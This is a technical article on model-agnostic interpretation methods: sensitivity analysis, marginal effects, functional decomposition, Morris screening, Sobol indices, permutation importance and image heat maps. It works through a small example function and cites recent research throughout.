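# Explaining a trained model with sensitivity analysis, marginal effects and clusters of data points

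## What the methods have in common

Interpretable machine learning develops ways to describe how a trained model turns its inputs into predictions. Training starts from a table of examples, such as patients with their age, their blood pressure and whether they later fell ill. A learning algorithm uses the table to produce a rule that gives a prediction for any new patient. Each input, such as age, is called a feature, and the rule is called the prediction function, or f. Some prediction functions are easy to understand. In a linear regression, the coefficient of age is the change in the prediction for one more year of age, and it is the same for every patient. A random forest averages the output of hundreds of decision trees and has no such coefficient. A neural network may have millions of coefficients, but reading them does very little to explain its predictions.

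An analyst can query a trained model by entering feature values, noting the prediction, and repeating this with different values. Methods that need only this work for any type of model and are called model-agnostic. Sensitivity analysis ranks the features by how much they change the output. Marginal effects measure how a prediction changes when a feature changes. Cluster-based explanations describe groups of similar data points, or groups of points that the model treats alike.

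### Four steps

Most of these methods are more similar than they appear. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) breaks each of the better-known ones into the same four steps. The analyst chooses data points, changes some of their feature values, has the model predict for the changed points, and aggregates the predictions into a number or a curve.

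A small function makes the steps concrete:

f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3

The three features are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, so one can check every answer by hand.

Suppose the analyst wants to know what x1 does. Four data points, each with its own x2 and x3, give the following predictions when x1 is first 0 and then 1:

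| Point | x2 | x3 | Prediction at x1 = 0 | Prediction at x1 = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

On average, moving x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the prediction. With more values of x1, each row would become a curve for one data point, and the average row would become the partial dependence curve of x1.

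The methods differ in how they carry out each step. The analyst may use a random subset of the data to save computation. The new feature values may come from other rows of the table or be values that no row contains, as when the analyst adds a year to everybody's age. Aggregation varies the most. Taking a mean gives a feature effect, which has a direction and a size, while taking a variance gives a measure of importance, which has only a size. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the table and records how much the model's prediction error grows, so it requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions. LIME fits this pattern least well. It trains a simple model on predictions near one data point and then interprets that model. Scholbeck and colleagues call it a special case and count the training as a form of aggregation, which stretches the usual meaning of the word.

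The last column of the table also contains explanations of three scopes. The change of 4 for point A is local because it concerns one data point. The average of 1 is global because it summarises all of them. Regional explanations fall between the two and concern a subgroup. The average change is 3.25 for A and C, where x3 is positive, and −1.25 for B and D, where x3 is negative. The global figure of 1 is a correct average but describes none of the four points well. In a linear model without interactions, all three scopes give the same answer. For other models, the analyst has to choose a scope before starting.

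### Splitting the prediction function into parts

The rows of the table disagree because of the term 3·x1·x3. The functional decomposition isolates such terms in any prediction function, even one without a readable formula. It writes the function as a constant, plus one effect for each single feature, plus one interaction for each pair of features, and so on up to a term that involves all the features. With three features, there are eight components.

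The recipe, in the form in which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, set it out, works upwards from the constant. To find the component of a set of features, hold these features at given values, average the prediction over all the others, and subtract every component that belongs to a smaller subset. For the example function:

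- The constant is the average of f over all three features. Each feature has mean 0, and so has the product of the independent features x1 and x3, so the constant is 0.
- For x1, averaging over x2 and x3 leaves x1 + 2·0 + 3·x1·0 = x1.
- For x2, averaging over x1 and x3 leaves 2·x2.
- For x3, averaging over x1 and x2 leaves 0 + 2·0 + 3·0·x3 = 0.
- For x1 and x3 together, averaging over x2 leaves x1 + 3·x1·x3. Subtracting the single-feature effects x1 and 0 gives the interaction 3·x1·x3.

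The remaining components are all 0. An interaction means that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. Here, each extra unit of x3 adds 3 to the prediction where x1 is 1 and subtracts 3 where x1 is −1. These changes cancel over the whole distribution, so x3 has a single-feature effect of exactly zero even though the model uses it heavily. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds its main illustration on nearly the same term, 3·x1·x2, where x2 takes only the values −1 and 1. The average effect of x1 is again zero, but its effect is 3·x1 in the region x2 = 1 and −3·x1 in the region x2 = −1, so two regional explanations recover the effect that the global one misses.

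Fumagalli and colleagues found something similar in real data. They trained a tree-based model on a standard data set of California house prices and measured how much of the variation in its predictions came from each feature. Median income had almost no effect alone but a strong one once they counted its interactions, especially those with latitude and longitude. This result calls for some caution, because latitude and longitude are related in California, and when features are related, this kind of measurement mixes their interactions with their overlap. Even so, a flat average curve does not prove that a feature is unimportant.

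When the features are independent, every component except the constant averages to zero and no two components are correlated, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of the variances of its components. Sobol indices, the best-known measures in sensitivity analysis, are shares of this sum.

The decomposition also depends on the data. If x3 had mean 1 instead of 0 and everything else stayed the same, the average over x2 and x3 would be x1 + 3·x1 = 4·x1, and the interaction would become 3·x1·(x3 − 1). The effect of x1 would be four times as large, even though the model's formula is the same. A single-feature effect therefore describes a model and a population together, and it can change when the same model is applied to patients of another hospital.

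### Dependent features

An interaction is a property of the model, while feature dependence is a statistical relationship between features in the data, such as floor area and number of rooms in houses. Newcomers often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. The example function has an interaction between two independent features, and a purely additive model of house prices has no interaction although its features are strongly related.

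The usual check for dependence, the Pearson correlation coefficient, detects only linear relations. If x is standard normal, x and its square have zero correlation, even though x determines its square. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) advises analysts to add at least one measure that also detects nonlinear relations.

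Dependence between features matters because every method above averages over the other features, and that average can use either their marginal or their conditional distribution. The marginal distribution is how the other features are distributed overall. The conditional distribution is how they are distributed among points that share a given value of the feature under study. The two are the same when the features are independent. If x1 and x3 in the example function have a correlation of 0.8, x1 still has mean 0 overall, but among points with x3 = 2 it has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6.

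The marginal average of the prediction is 0 at every value of x3, including x3 = 2. The conditional average is 0.8·x3 + 2.4·x3², which is 11.2 at x3 = 2. Both are correct. The conditional average is the average prediction for the points that really have x3 = 2. Its 0.8·x3 part comes from the model's separate x1 term and appears only because x1 tends to be high when x3 is high. Molnar and colleagues describe marginal methods as true to the model and conditional methods as true to the data. A drawback of conditional methods is that they can assign an effect to a feature the model never uses. In a simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues, the target depended on three features, and a fourth was pure noise. With correlations of 0.9 between all four, the conditional version gave the noise feature as large an individual effect as the other three.

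The marginal reading also has a drawback. It involves extrapolation, that is, predictions for feature combinations with little or no training data. In the example, the marginal average at x3 = 2 combines this value with x1 values from the whole data set, half of which are negative, but only about 4 in 1,000 real points with x3 = 2 have a negative x1. Half of the predictions in the average are therefore for combinations that almost never occur. This does no harm when the formula is known, but a trained model has had almost nothing to learn from in that area, so its predictions there can be arbitrary. With houses, this would be like predicting the price of ten rooms on forty square metres. Extrapolation can occur even when features are independent, as Molnar and colleagues point out. If a feature has a few extreme values, an evenly spaced grid between its minimum and maximum places many points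 in the empty stretch between the bulk of the data and the outliers.

Whether extrapolation counts as an error depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know how a model will behave on strange inputs should test it on them, but a doctor who wants to learn about patients from the model should avoid them.

The functional decomposition also has to change when features are dependent, because its components become correlated and are no longer unique. The standard remedy is to require that an interaction contain nothing that a function of fewer of its features could capture. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this makes the components unique again under mild conditions on the data, and supplies an explicit set of building blocks for estimating them. When two features are correlated, each carries some information about the other, so this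 requirement moves part of their product into the single-feature effects. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) gives a formula for this. For 3·x1·x3 with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives x3 a single-feature effect of about 1.46·(x3² − 1), where x3 had none before. The effect of x3 in the same model can therefore be flat or either of two different parabolas, depending on the convention, so a report that leaves out the convention is hard to interpret.

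### Where the three families come from

Researchers in separate fields developed the three families of methods, mostly without reading each other's work. *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Scholbeck, 2024), a six-paper dissertation at the University of Munich, brought them together.

Of the three methods, sensitivity analysis has been an organised discipline the longest. It grew out of the design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers and environmental scientists began to rely on computer simulations, for instance of how rainfall becomes river flow. Such a simulation can have dozens of uncertain inputs, and its users needed to know which ones to measure more accurately. Work remained scattered across hydrology, nuclear safety, economics and other fields.

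Marginal effects come from applied statistics, mainly econometrics, and are also used in psychology and medical research. The coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, do not translate directly into changes in probability, so economists use marginal effects to express them that way. Many economists define a marginal effect as a derivative, the slope of the prediction at a point. Scholbeck prefers the forward marginal effect, the exact change in the prediction for a stated change in a feature, because the slope of a curved function can indicate a change that does not occur.

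Cluster explanations belong to unsupervised learning, where the data have no outcome to predict. A clustering algorithm sorts data points into groups so that points within a group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Most such algorithms return group labels without explaining them. Interpretability research had concentrated almost entirely on models that predict an outcome, and Scholbeck extended the four steps to clustering. The analyst again chooses points and changes their features. Instead of making a prediction, the analyst then assigns each changed point to an existing cluster without rerunning the clustering. According to the dissertation, nobody has yet tested the approach enough to judge how well it explains clusters in practice, and the field lacks a convincing definition of what an explanation of a cluster is.

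### Interpretation as sensitivity analysis

*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers in the dissertation, argues that interpreting a machine learning model is sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning. This is a stronger claim than saying that the methods resemble each other.

Part of Scholbeck and colleagues' case is historical. The functional decomposition goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, and sensitivity analysts built Sobol indices on it. Its key operation, averaging over some of a function's features to get a function of the rest, reappeared in machine learning in 2001 as partial dependence. The decomposition itself is now known in machine learning as functional ANOVA, and many who use it there don't know its earlier history. *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* (2012) traces the analysis of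 variance back to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923, who split the variance in experiments with a finite grid of conditions; Hoeffding extended the idea to functions. Scholbeck and colleagues also describe other overlaps between the two fields. Machine learning researchers who change a model's settings one by one to see which of them matter call this ablation analysis, and it closely resembles the one-factor-at-a-time designs of sensitivity analysis. Grouping related inputs before ranking them was a topic in sensitivity analysis decades earlier than in machine learning.

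The methods also have a formal similarity. Sensitivity analysts study systems of connected functions, in which the output of one function is the input of the next. Scholbeck and colleagues describe machine learning as such a system. A learning algorithm takes settings and data and returns a model, and an explanation method takes the model and returns an explanation. In this description, any explanation measures how some output of the system responds to some input. In support, they cite work that applied partial dependence and the functional decomposition to the learning algorithm's settings, with prediction error as the output. The methods worked there without any change to their principles.

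How much this proves depends on how sensitivity analysis is defined. Scholbeck and colleagues define it as the study of how inputs influence a model's output, which is so broad that it would be hard to find an explanation of a prediction that doesn't qualify. The dissertation also quotes a narrower textbook definition, the study of how uncertainty in the output comes from uncertainty in the inputs. This definition covers Sobol indices well, but it covers the curve of a single patient less well. The historical evidence is the more persuasive part of the argument because it shows that researchers duplicated work.

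Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim that every conceivable interpretation fits their scheme. They leave out unsupervised learning, though they mention early work on clusters as promising. They also leave out causal questions, because a sensitivity describes the model's prediction, and working out whether changing a feature would change the real outcome requires assumptions that querying the model cannot supply. The most important limit in practice concerns dependent features. Classical methods spread their queries evenly over the input range because a simulation built from physical laws is meant to give meaningful answers throughout that range. A trained model has no physical laws to support its predictions where training data are lacking. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing differences only where the training data are dense, which is possible for only some methods.

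Machine learning could borrow working habits as well as methods from sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysts state before they start whether they want to find the most important inputs or discard the unimportant ones, because the two aims call for different measures. They also screen the inputs first with a method that needs few queries, then run the more demanding calculations on the inputs that remain.

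## Ranking the inputs by how much they move the output

### Purpose and ranges

Sensitivity analysts call the search for the most important inputs factor prioritization. They look for the input whose exact value, once known, would most reduce the uncertainty of the output. A hospital could use this to decide which blood test to make more precise. The search for unimportant inputs is called factor fixing, because the analyst can fix such an input at any reasonable value and the output will hardly change. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) warn in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* that ranking the inputs is not enough for either aim. Inputs with importance shares of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 can be ranked, but they matter about equally. With shares of 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02, the first input clearly deserves better measurement and the third could be fixed.

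Each input then needs a range and a distribution, and these choices can decide the result. In the example function f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3, with independent standard normal inputs, the term 2·x2 contributes 4 to a total variance of 14. If x2 had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same term would contribute 36 to a total of 46, and x2 would lead any ranking by variance. Newman and colleagues found the ranges particularly critical in their work with environmental simulators. In STICS, a simulator of crop growth, some input combinations gave barley plants an implausibly large leaf area, so the team narrowed the ranges and ran the simulator again. An analyst who is unsure of the right ranges can draw several plausible sets and repeat the whole analysis for each.

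For a trained model, the range of each input can be taken from the training data. Most of the methods below also draw each input independently of the others, which can produce impossible data points. Schuler (2025), in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, trained a classifier to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and ranked its features by their share of the output variance. Passenger class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard ranked highest. Sex ranked low, although LIME explanations for two individual passengers put it among the main factors for both. The encoding may explain this. Schuler's tool turns sex into two yes-or-no columns, one for female and one for male, and sampling them independently would create passengers who are both or neither. Treating the two columns as a single input would avoid this problem.

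### Screening with the Morris method

The statistician Max Morris published the standard screening method in 1991. It uses elementary effects. An elementary effect is the change in the output when one input moves by a step, divided by the size of the step. The analyst first rescales the inputs to a common range, so that a step in income is comparable with a step in age, and then builds paths:

1. Pick a random starting point and run the model there.
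2. Move one input by a step and run the model again. The change in the output, divided by the step, is an elementary effect of that input.
3. From the new point, move another input, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat the procedure from other random starting points.

With k inputs, a path has k + 1 points and gives one elementary effect per input, so r paths cost r(k + 1) model runs. Two paths through the example function, with a step of 1, look like this:

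| Path | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Input moved | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | start | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | x1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | x3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | x2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 4 | start | |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 6 | x2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | x1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x3 | −3 |

The analyst summarises the effects of each input by their mean and their standard deviation. The two effects of x3 are 3 and −3, so their mean is 0 even though x3 moved the output both times. Because of such cancellation, later users added the mean of the absolute values, a change that *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) credits to Campolongo and colleagues. With very many paths and normally distributed inputs, the summaries for the example function settle at these values:

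| Input | Elementary effect | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 + 3·x3 | 1 | 2.53 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| x3 | 3·x1 | 0 | 2.39 | 3 |

An input with a mean absolute value near zero is a candidate for being held constant. A large value with no spread, as for x2, means the input has the same effect everywhere. A large spread means the effect varies from place to place, either because the input interacts with others or because its effect is curved. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, point out that the method cannot tell these two causes apart. A mean absolute value of 2.53 against 2.00 supports a ranking, but these values do not measure the share of the output's variation that x1 or any other input accounts for.

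Morris screening needs relatively few model runs. Newman and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 per input. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses Morris screening instead of variance-based methods for this reason. The designs with the fewest runs carry some risk of discarding an input that matters. An adaptive variant described in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) therefore adds runs for the inputs that appear weak, because the analyst is about to drop them.

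### The trouble with moving one input at a time

A Morris path changes one input at a time, and such designs have a poor reputation. The criticism applies mainly to the simplest version, in which the analyst changes one input from a single base point, returns to that point and changes the next. If the base point of the example function is the average point, with all inputs at 0, a step of 1 changes the output by 1 for x1, by 2 for x2 and by 0 for x3. The effect of x3 is 3·x1, and x1 stays at 0 while x3 moves, so the analyst would discard x3.

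More inputs make the problem worse. If the base point is the centre of the input space, every point of such a design lies within the largest ball that fits inside it. With two inputs, the ball is a circle in a square and covers 79% of the area. With three inputs it covers 52% of the volume, and with ten it covers 0.25%. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes the explored fraction as shrinking super-exponentially with the number of inputs.

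Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model without interactions, where an effect measured in one place holds everywhere, but many people use it on other kinds of models. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed published papers field by field. In economics and finance, 8 of 18 papers varied one input at a time and 5 used a global method, though 16 of the 18 models were nonlinear. In medicine, 30 papers varied one input at a time and 26 used a global method. Computer science did better, with 9 and 21. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Morris method, because its paths start in many different places. With only a few paths, though, an influential input can still look weak by chance.

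### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices replace the order of importance with shares of the output variance. The first-order index of an input is

S_i = Var(E[f | x_i]) / Var(f)

To obtain the numerator, hold x_i at a value, average the output over all other inputs, and take the variance of this average as x_i changes. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(f | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(f)

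The total index of an input x_i uses the variance that x_i causes when all the other inputs are held fixed, averaged over the values of those inputs. In the functional decomposition, the first-order index uses the variance of the single-feature effect of x_i, and the total index adds the variance of every interaction that involves x_i.

In the example function, the components x1, 2·x2 and 3·x1·x3 have variances of 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 14.

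| Index | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 0 |
| Total | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |

x2 is the most important input and x3 is irrelevant by the first-order index, but x1 is the most important by the total index, with x3 close behind and x2 last. The total indices add up to 23/14 because the interaction between x1 and x3 counts toward both inputs.

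Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Learning the exact value of x2 reduces the variance of the output from 14 to 10. Learning x1 reduces it to 13 on average, and learning x3 does not reduce it on average. If there is money to measure only one input better, it should go to x2. If the analyst instead wants to simplify the model by fixing an input at zero, fixing x2 removes 4 units of variance, but fixing x3 removes 9. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, match first-order indices with factor prioritization and total indices with factor fixing. An input is safe to fix only if its total index is close to zero, and the example function has no such input.

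### Estimating the indices

Few models have a formula from which one can read off these variances, so analysts estimate them by random sampling. They draw two tables of inputs, A and B, with N rows each. For every input i they then make a copy of A, called C, in which column i comes from B. A row of A and the matching row of C differ only in x_i, so any difference between their outputs is due to x_i. An estimator by Jansen uses this directly:

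T_i ≈ [1/(2N) · Σ (f(A_j) − f(C_j))²] / Var(f)

The factor of one half is there because the difference of two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. Suppose a row of A is (1, 1, 1), with an output of 6, and the matching row of B has x3 = −0.5. The swapped row is (1, 1, −0.5), with an output of 1.5, so half the squared difference between the outputs is 10.125. In general, the difference is 3·x1·(x3 − x3′), where x3′ is the value from B. Over many rows, its square averages 9·1·2 = 18. Half of that is 9, the numerator of the total index of x3.

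The first-order index needs no additional model runs. Matching rows of B and C share only column i, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs is the variance that remains, on average, when x_i is known. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the numerator of S_i, which for x2 is 14 − 10 = 4.

The procedure runs the model on A, on B and on one swapped table per input, which makes N(k + 2) runs for N rows and k inputs. With ten inputs and 1,000 rows, that is 12,000 runs, compared with 220 for 20 Morris paths. Too few rows can produce contradictory results. In theory, an input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that common estimators can violate this rule. When Newman and colleagues checked their results by increasing the number of input combinations from 3,000 to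 10,000, the rankings for some outputs still changed in two of their three simulators.

The choice of formula for estimating the total index also affects accuracy. Earlier comparisons often tested a few formulas on one or two standard functions, and which formula did best depended on that choice. Puy and colleagues therefore compared eight formulas while randomly varying the test function, the input distributions, the number of inputs (from 3 to 100) and the number of runs (from 10 to 1,000). Jansen's formula and one by Janon and Monod were among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for estimating the true index values.

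### Emulators

When one run of a simulator takes hours, running it thousands of times is impractical. The usual solution is an emulator, a fast model trained to imitate the slow one. The analyst runs the simulator at well-spread inputs, trains the emulator on the results and calculates the indices from it. Francom and Nachtsheim tried this on a model with ten inputs that predicts the stress in a metal under load. An emulator trained on 1,000 runs gave the same first-order and total indices as two million runs of FAST, an efficient direct method based on Fourier analysis. FAST was unreliable with 1,000 runs. It became more accurate than the emulator only at tens of thousands of runs, where the emulator's own error limited its accuracy. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, add that an emulator puts another opaque model between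 the analyst and the system.

Models trained on tabular data rarely need an emulator because they make predictions quickly. Schuler trained a model on 100,000 rows and computed its indices in under a second on an ordinary laptop. When an analyst has a table of observations but no simulator, the trained model takes the simulator's place. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, estimates first-order indices this way and proves that the estimates converge to the right values as the amount of data grows. She adds a second index that measures how much predictive performance depends on having a given input, across many subsets of the other inputs. With a limited sample, such indices describe the real process only as well as the trained model fits it.

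### Derivative-based measures

As the steps of the Morris method shrink, elementary effects become slopes. Derivative-based measures average the squared slope over the input distribution:

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

The slope of the example function in x1 is 1 + 3·x3, and its square averages 1 + 9 = 10. The average squared slopes in x2 and x3 are 4 and 9. These three averages are the numerators of the total indices.

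The connection is a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary if its slopes are small. For a function of one variable with mean zero, the variance is at most C times the mean squared slope, where C depends on the distribution of the variable and equals 1 for a standard normal. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) carries this over to many inputs in a short proof. Hold all inputs except x_i fixed and subtract the average over x_i. The result is a function of x_i with mean zero, so the inequality applies. Averaging over the other inputs and dividing by the variance of the output gives

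T_i ≤ C·ν_i / Var(f)

The bound is exact for the example function because f is a straight line in each input when the others stay fixed. It is looser for curved functions. For example, f = x², with x standard normal, has variance 2 and slope 2x. The squared slope averages 4, so the bound is 4/2 = 2, although no index can exceed 1. Similarly, 200 runs of Francom and Nachtsheim's metal model gave the dominant input a bound of 1.6. The bounds from those runs also correctly ruled out two inputs that had no influence. A small bound therefore justifies dropping an input, but a large bound doesn't show that the input matters. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) presents the bound as a screening tool that takes little computation.

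Slope-based measures work poorly for random forests and other tree-based models. These models' predictions are flat almost everywhere and jump at a few thresholds, so the slope is zero at nearly every point, even for a feature that the model uses heavily. The Morris method avoids this problem because its finite steps can cross the thresholds.

### Permutation feature importance

Permutation feature importance, the most popular importance measure in machine learning, is the increase in a model's average error after the analyst shuffles one column of the data. Leo Breiman introduced it with random forests in 2001. It comes from a different tradition than sensitivity analysis but measures nearly the same thing.

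Suppose that the model is the true regression function, so that the outcome is y = f(x) + e, where e is noise with mean zero. Suppose also that the features are independent and that the error is the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Before shuffling, the average error is the average of e². Afterwards, the prediction is f(x′), where x′ has a value of feature i from another row, and the error is (f(x) − f(x′) + e)². The noise is unrelated to the difference between the predictions, so the average error is now the average of (f(x) − f(x′))² plus the average of e². Subtracting the original error leaves

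importance of x_i = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] = 2·T_i·Var(f)

This is the squared difference from Jansen's estimator without the factor of one half, so the permutation importances in the example function, 20, 8 and 18, are twice the variances in the numerators of the total indices. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove this relation for a perfect predictor. They also tested it by fitting a linear model, a random forest and a neural network to simulated data from a linear function of ten features. The estimated importances agreed with the theoretical ones for all three models when the features were independent, but correlation between features breaks this agreement.

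The Sobol index and permutation importance can also disagree when the model is flawed. Suppose the outcome is 2·x2 plus noise, but the model has wrongly learned 2·x2 + x1. The total Sobol index of x1 in this model is 1/5. Its permutation importance on new data is zero, because shuffling x1 replaces one useless number with another and the error stays the same. The Sobol index measures how much a feature moves the predictions, while permutation importance also depends on whether the feature makes them more accurate. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a patient's postcode should therefore not rely on permutation importance alone.

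*MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that several common random forest implementations of this score estimate different quantities. One version averages (f(x) − f(x′))², as above. Another averages the shuffled predictions first and then takes the squared difference, which for independent features gives the variance, here 10, 4 and 9. Both versions give the same ranking here, but raw scores from software packages that use different versions are not comparable.

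### Variance as the only summary

Sobol indices summarise the output's whole distribution by its variance, and Scholbeck and colleagues report the common complaint that this discards too much information. In the example function, when x3 is known, the output is normal with mean 0 and variance (1 + 3·x3)² + 4. Its standard deviation is 2 at x3 = −1/3 and about 7.3 at x3 = 2. The value of x3 therefore strongly affects how extreme the output may be, but its first-order index is zero because the mean is 0 whatever the value of x3.

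Another criticism is that the indices depend on the scale of the output. If the output is exp(x1 + x2) and both inputs are standard normal, each input has a first-order index of 0.27, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 46% of the variance. Taking the logarithm turns the function into x1 + x2, which raises each index to 0.5 and removes the interaction. The same issue arises with a classifier, because an analyst can study either its probabilities or the log-odds behind them.

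Moment-independent measures compare entire distributions. The delta index of an input x_i is half the area between the density of the output when all inputs vary and its density when x_i is fixed, averaged over the values of x_i. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for an output and its logarithm. Other measures use optimal transport, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The index in the software package *gsaot* (2025) is zero only if the output is statistically independent of the input. It includes a variance-based part, which shows how much of the sensitivity a variance-based analysis would have found.

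Estimates of such indices tend to be above zero even for irrelevant inputs, because two finite samples never have identical distributions. *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026), a study of groundwater sulfate maps, handles this by adding a dummy input, a column of random numbers that cannot affect the output. The indices of real inputs have to exceed the dummy's index.

Moment-independent measures address the complaints about prioritization well, but they do not replace the total index for factor fixing. Suppose the output is the product of two independent inputs, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Fixing either input leaves the output's distribution unchanged, so both have a delta index of zero. Yet each has a total index of 1, and fixing both would remove all variation in the output.

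### How far the methods agree

Francom and Nachtsheim applied all the main techniques to their metal model, so the techniques can be compared directly on their results and the number of runs they need. According to the Sobol indices, input 6 alone explains about 70% of the variance, input 3 about 10% and input 7 about 5%. An interaction between inputs 3 and 6 adds 6%, and inputs 4 and 8 have no effect. Four Morris paths, 44 runs in total, were enough to identify inputs 6, 3 and 7 as the most important. A design from the statistics of physical experiments used only 25 runs, with each input set to a low, middle or high value. In a regression on those runs that included products and squares of the inputs, inputs 6, 3 and 7 and two of their interactions explained 95% of the variation.

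Inputs 4 and 8 also mattered little under the delta index, but inputs 6, 3 and 7 were closer in importance, and input 7 ranked second instead of input 3. Both rankings are valid, because the first measures each input's effect on the output's variance, while the delta index measures its effect on the output's whole distribution.

This test was fairly easy because one input dominated and Francom and Nachtsheim had simplified the problem so that the inputs were independent. In a broader test, Newman and colleagues applied seven methods to three simulators with 6 to 13 inputs each and found that the rankings were generally similar. They found Sobol indices the easiest to interpret and used regression trees to examine interactions more closely. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) reports agreement between methods that differ more from each other. It screened the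 inputs of Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, with the Morris method, then trained a tree-based model on the results and applied SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. The three most important inputs were largely the same under both methods. Because both analyses used the same simulator runs, an error in the design of those runs could have affected both.

At most, one can expect different methods to agree on the inputs at the top of the ranking. Francom and Nachtsheim advise choosing a method first by how many model runs are feasible, then by whether the inputs vary independently, and last by the kind of information the method provides.

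### Sobol indices for image regions

An image has no named inputs, and a single pixel means little. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) divides an image into an 11 by 11 grid and gives each region a random number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the region fades towards a uniform colour. These 121 numbers are the inputs, and the network's score for a class, such as "cat", is the output. The paper then estimates each region's total index with Jansen's formula and displays the results as a heat map. With 32 rows per table, this takes 32·(121 + 2) = 3,936 predictions for one image. 32 rows are enough partly because the numbers are quasi-random, so they cover the input space more evenly than ordinary random numbers.

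The Sobol method was compared mainly with RISE, which also hides random parts of an image and needs only the network's predictions. One test checks whether the pixel ranked most important lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. For the ResNet50 network on one standard image collection, the Sobol method succeeded in 89.6% of cases and took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE succeeded in 86.4% and took 13.2 seconds. Grad-CAM reached 90.4% in a small fraction of a second, but it needs access to the network's internal activations, which companies often do not provide.

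Another test greys out the pixels in order of importance and records how fast the score falls. On a related network, the Sobol method got 0.121, compared with 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for a random order (lower is better). The Sobol method is only slightly more accurate than RISE, and the time it saves is the stronger argument for using it.

Variance is never negative, so a region that lowers the score for "cat" can get as high an index as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues tried to fix this by hiding each region once and using the direction of the change in score to add a sign to its index. The signed version did better in some tests and worse in others.

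The method was weaker on text. Fel and colleagues removed random words from film reviews and recorded the effect on two classifiers. Leaving out one word at a time gave better explanations. For BERT, a language model, it scored 0.531 against the method's 0.662, where lower is again better. The researchers traced the problem to the input distribution, because their random masks deleted half the words on average, often including the ones that carried the opinion. When they deleted far fewer words, the method's score improved to 0.527, so the result depended on the range of the inputs, as it had with the crop simulator.

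These tests measure whether a heat map matches the network or a human-drawn box, but a map can do well on both without helping anyone. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that in trials with users, such maps were good enough to reveal biases in simple situations but did little to help people understand a model in complex ones.

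## What sensitivity indices mean when inputs are correlated

### Why the shares stop adding up

Sobol indices divide the output variance among the inputs, but this only works if the inputs are independent. If f = x1 + x2, and both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the output variance is 1 + 1 + 2·0.9 = 3.8. The first two terms come from x1 and x2 separately. The third is twice their covariance, so it belongs to neither input alone, and it makes up almost half the total.

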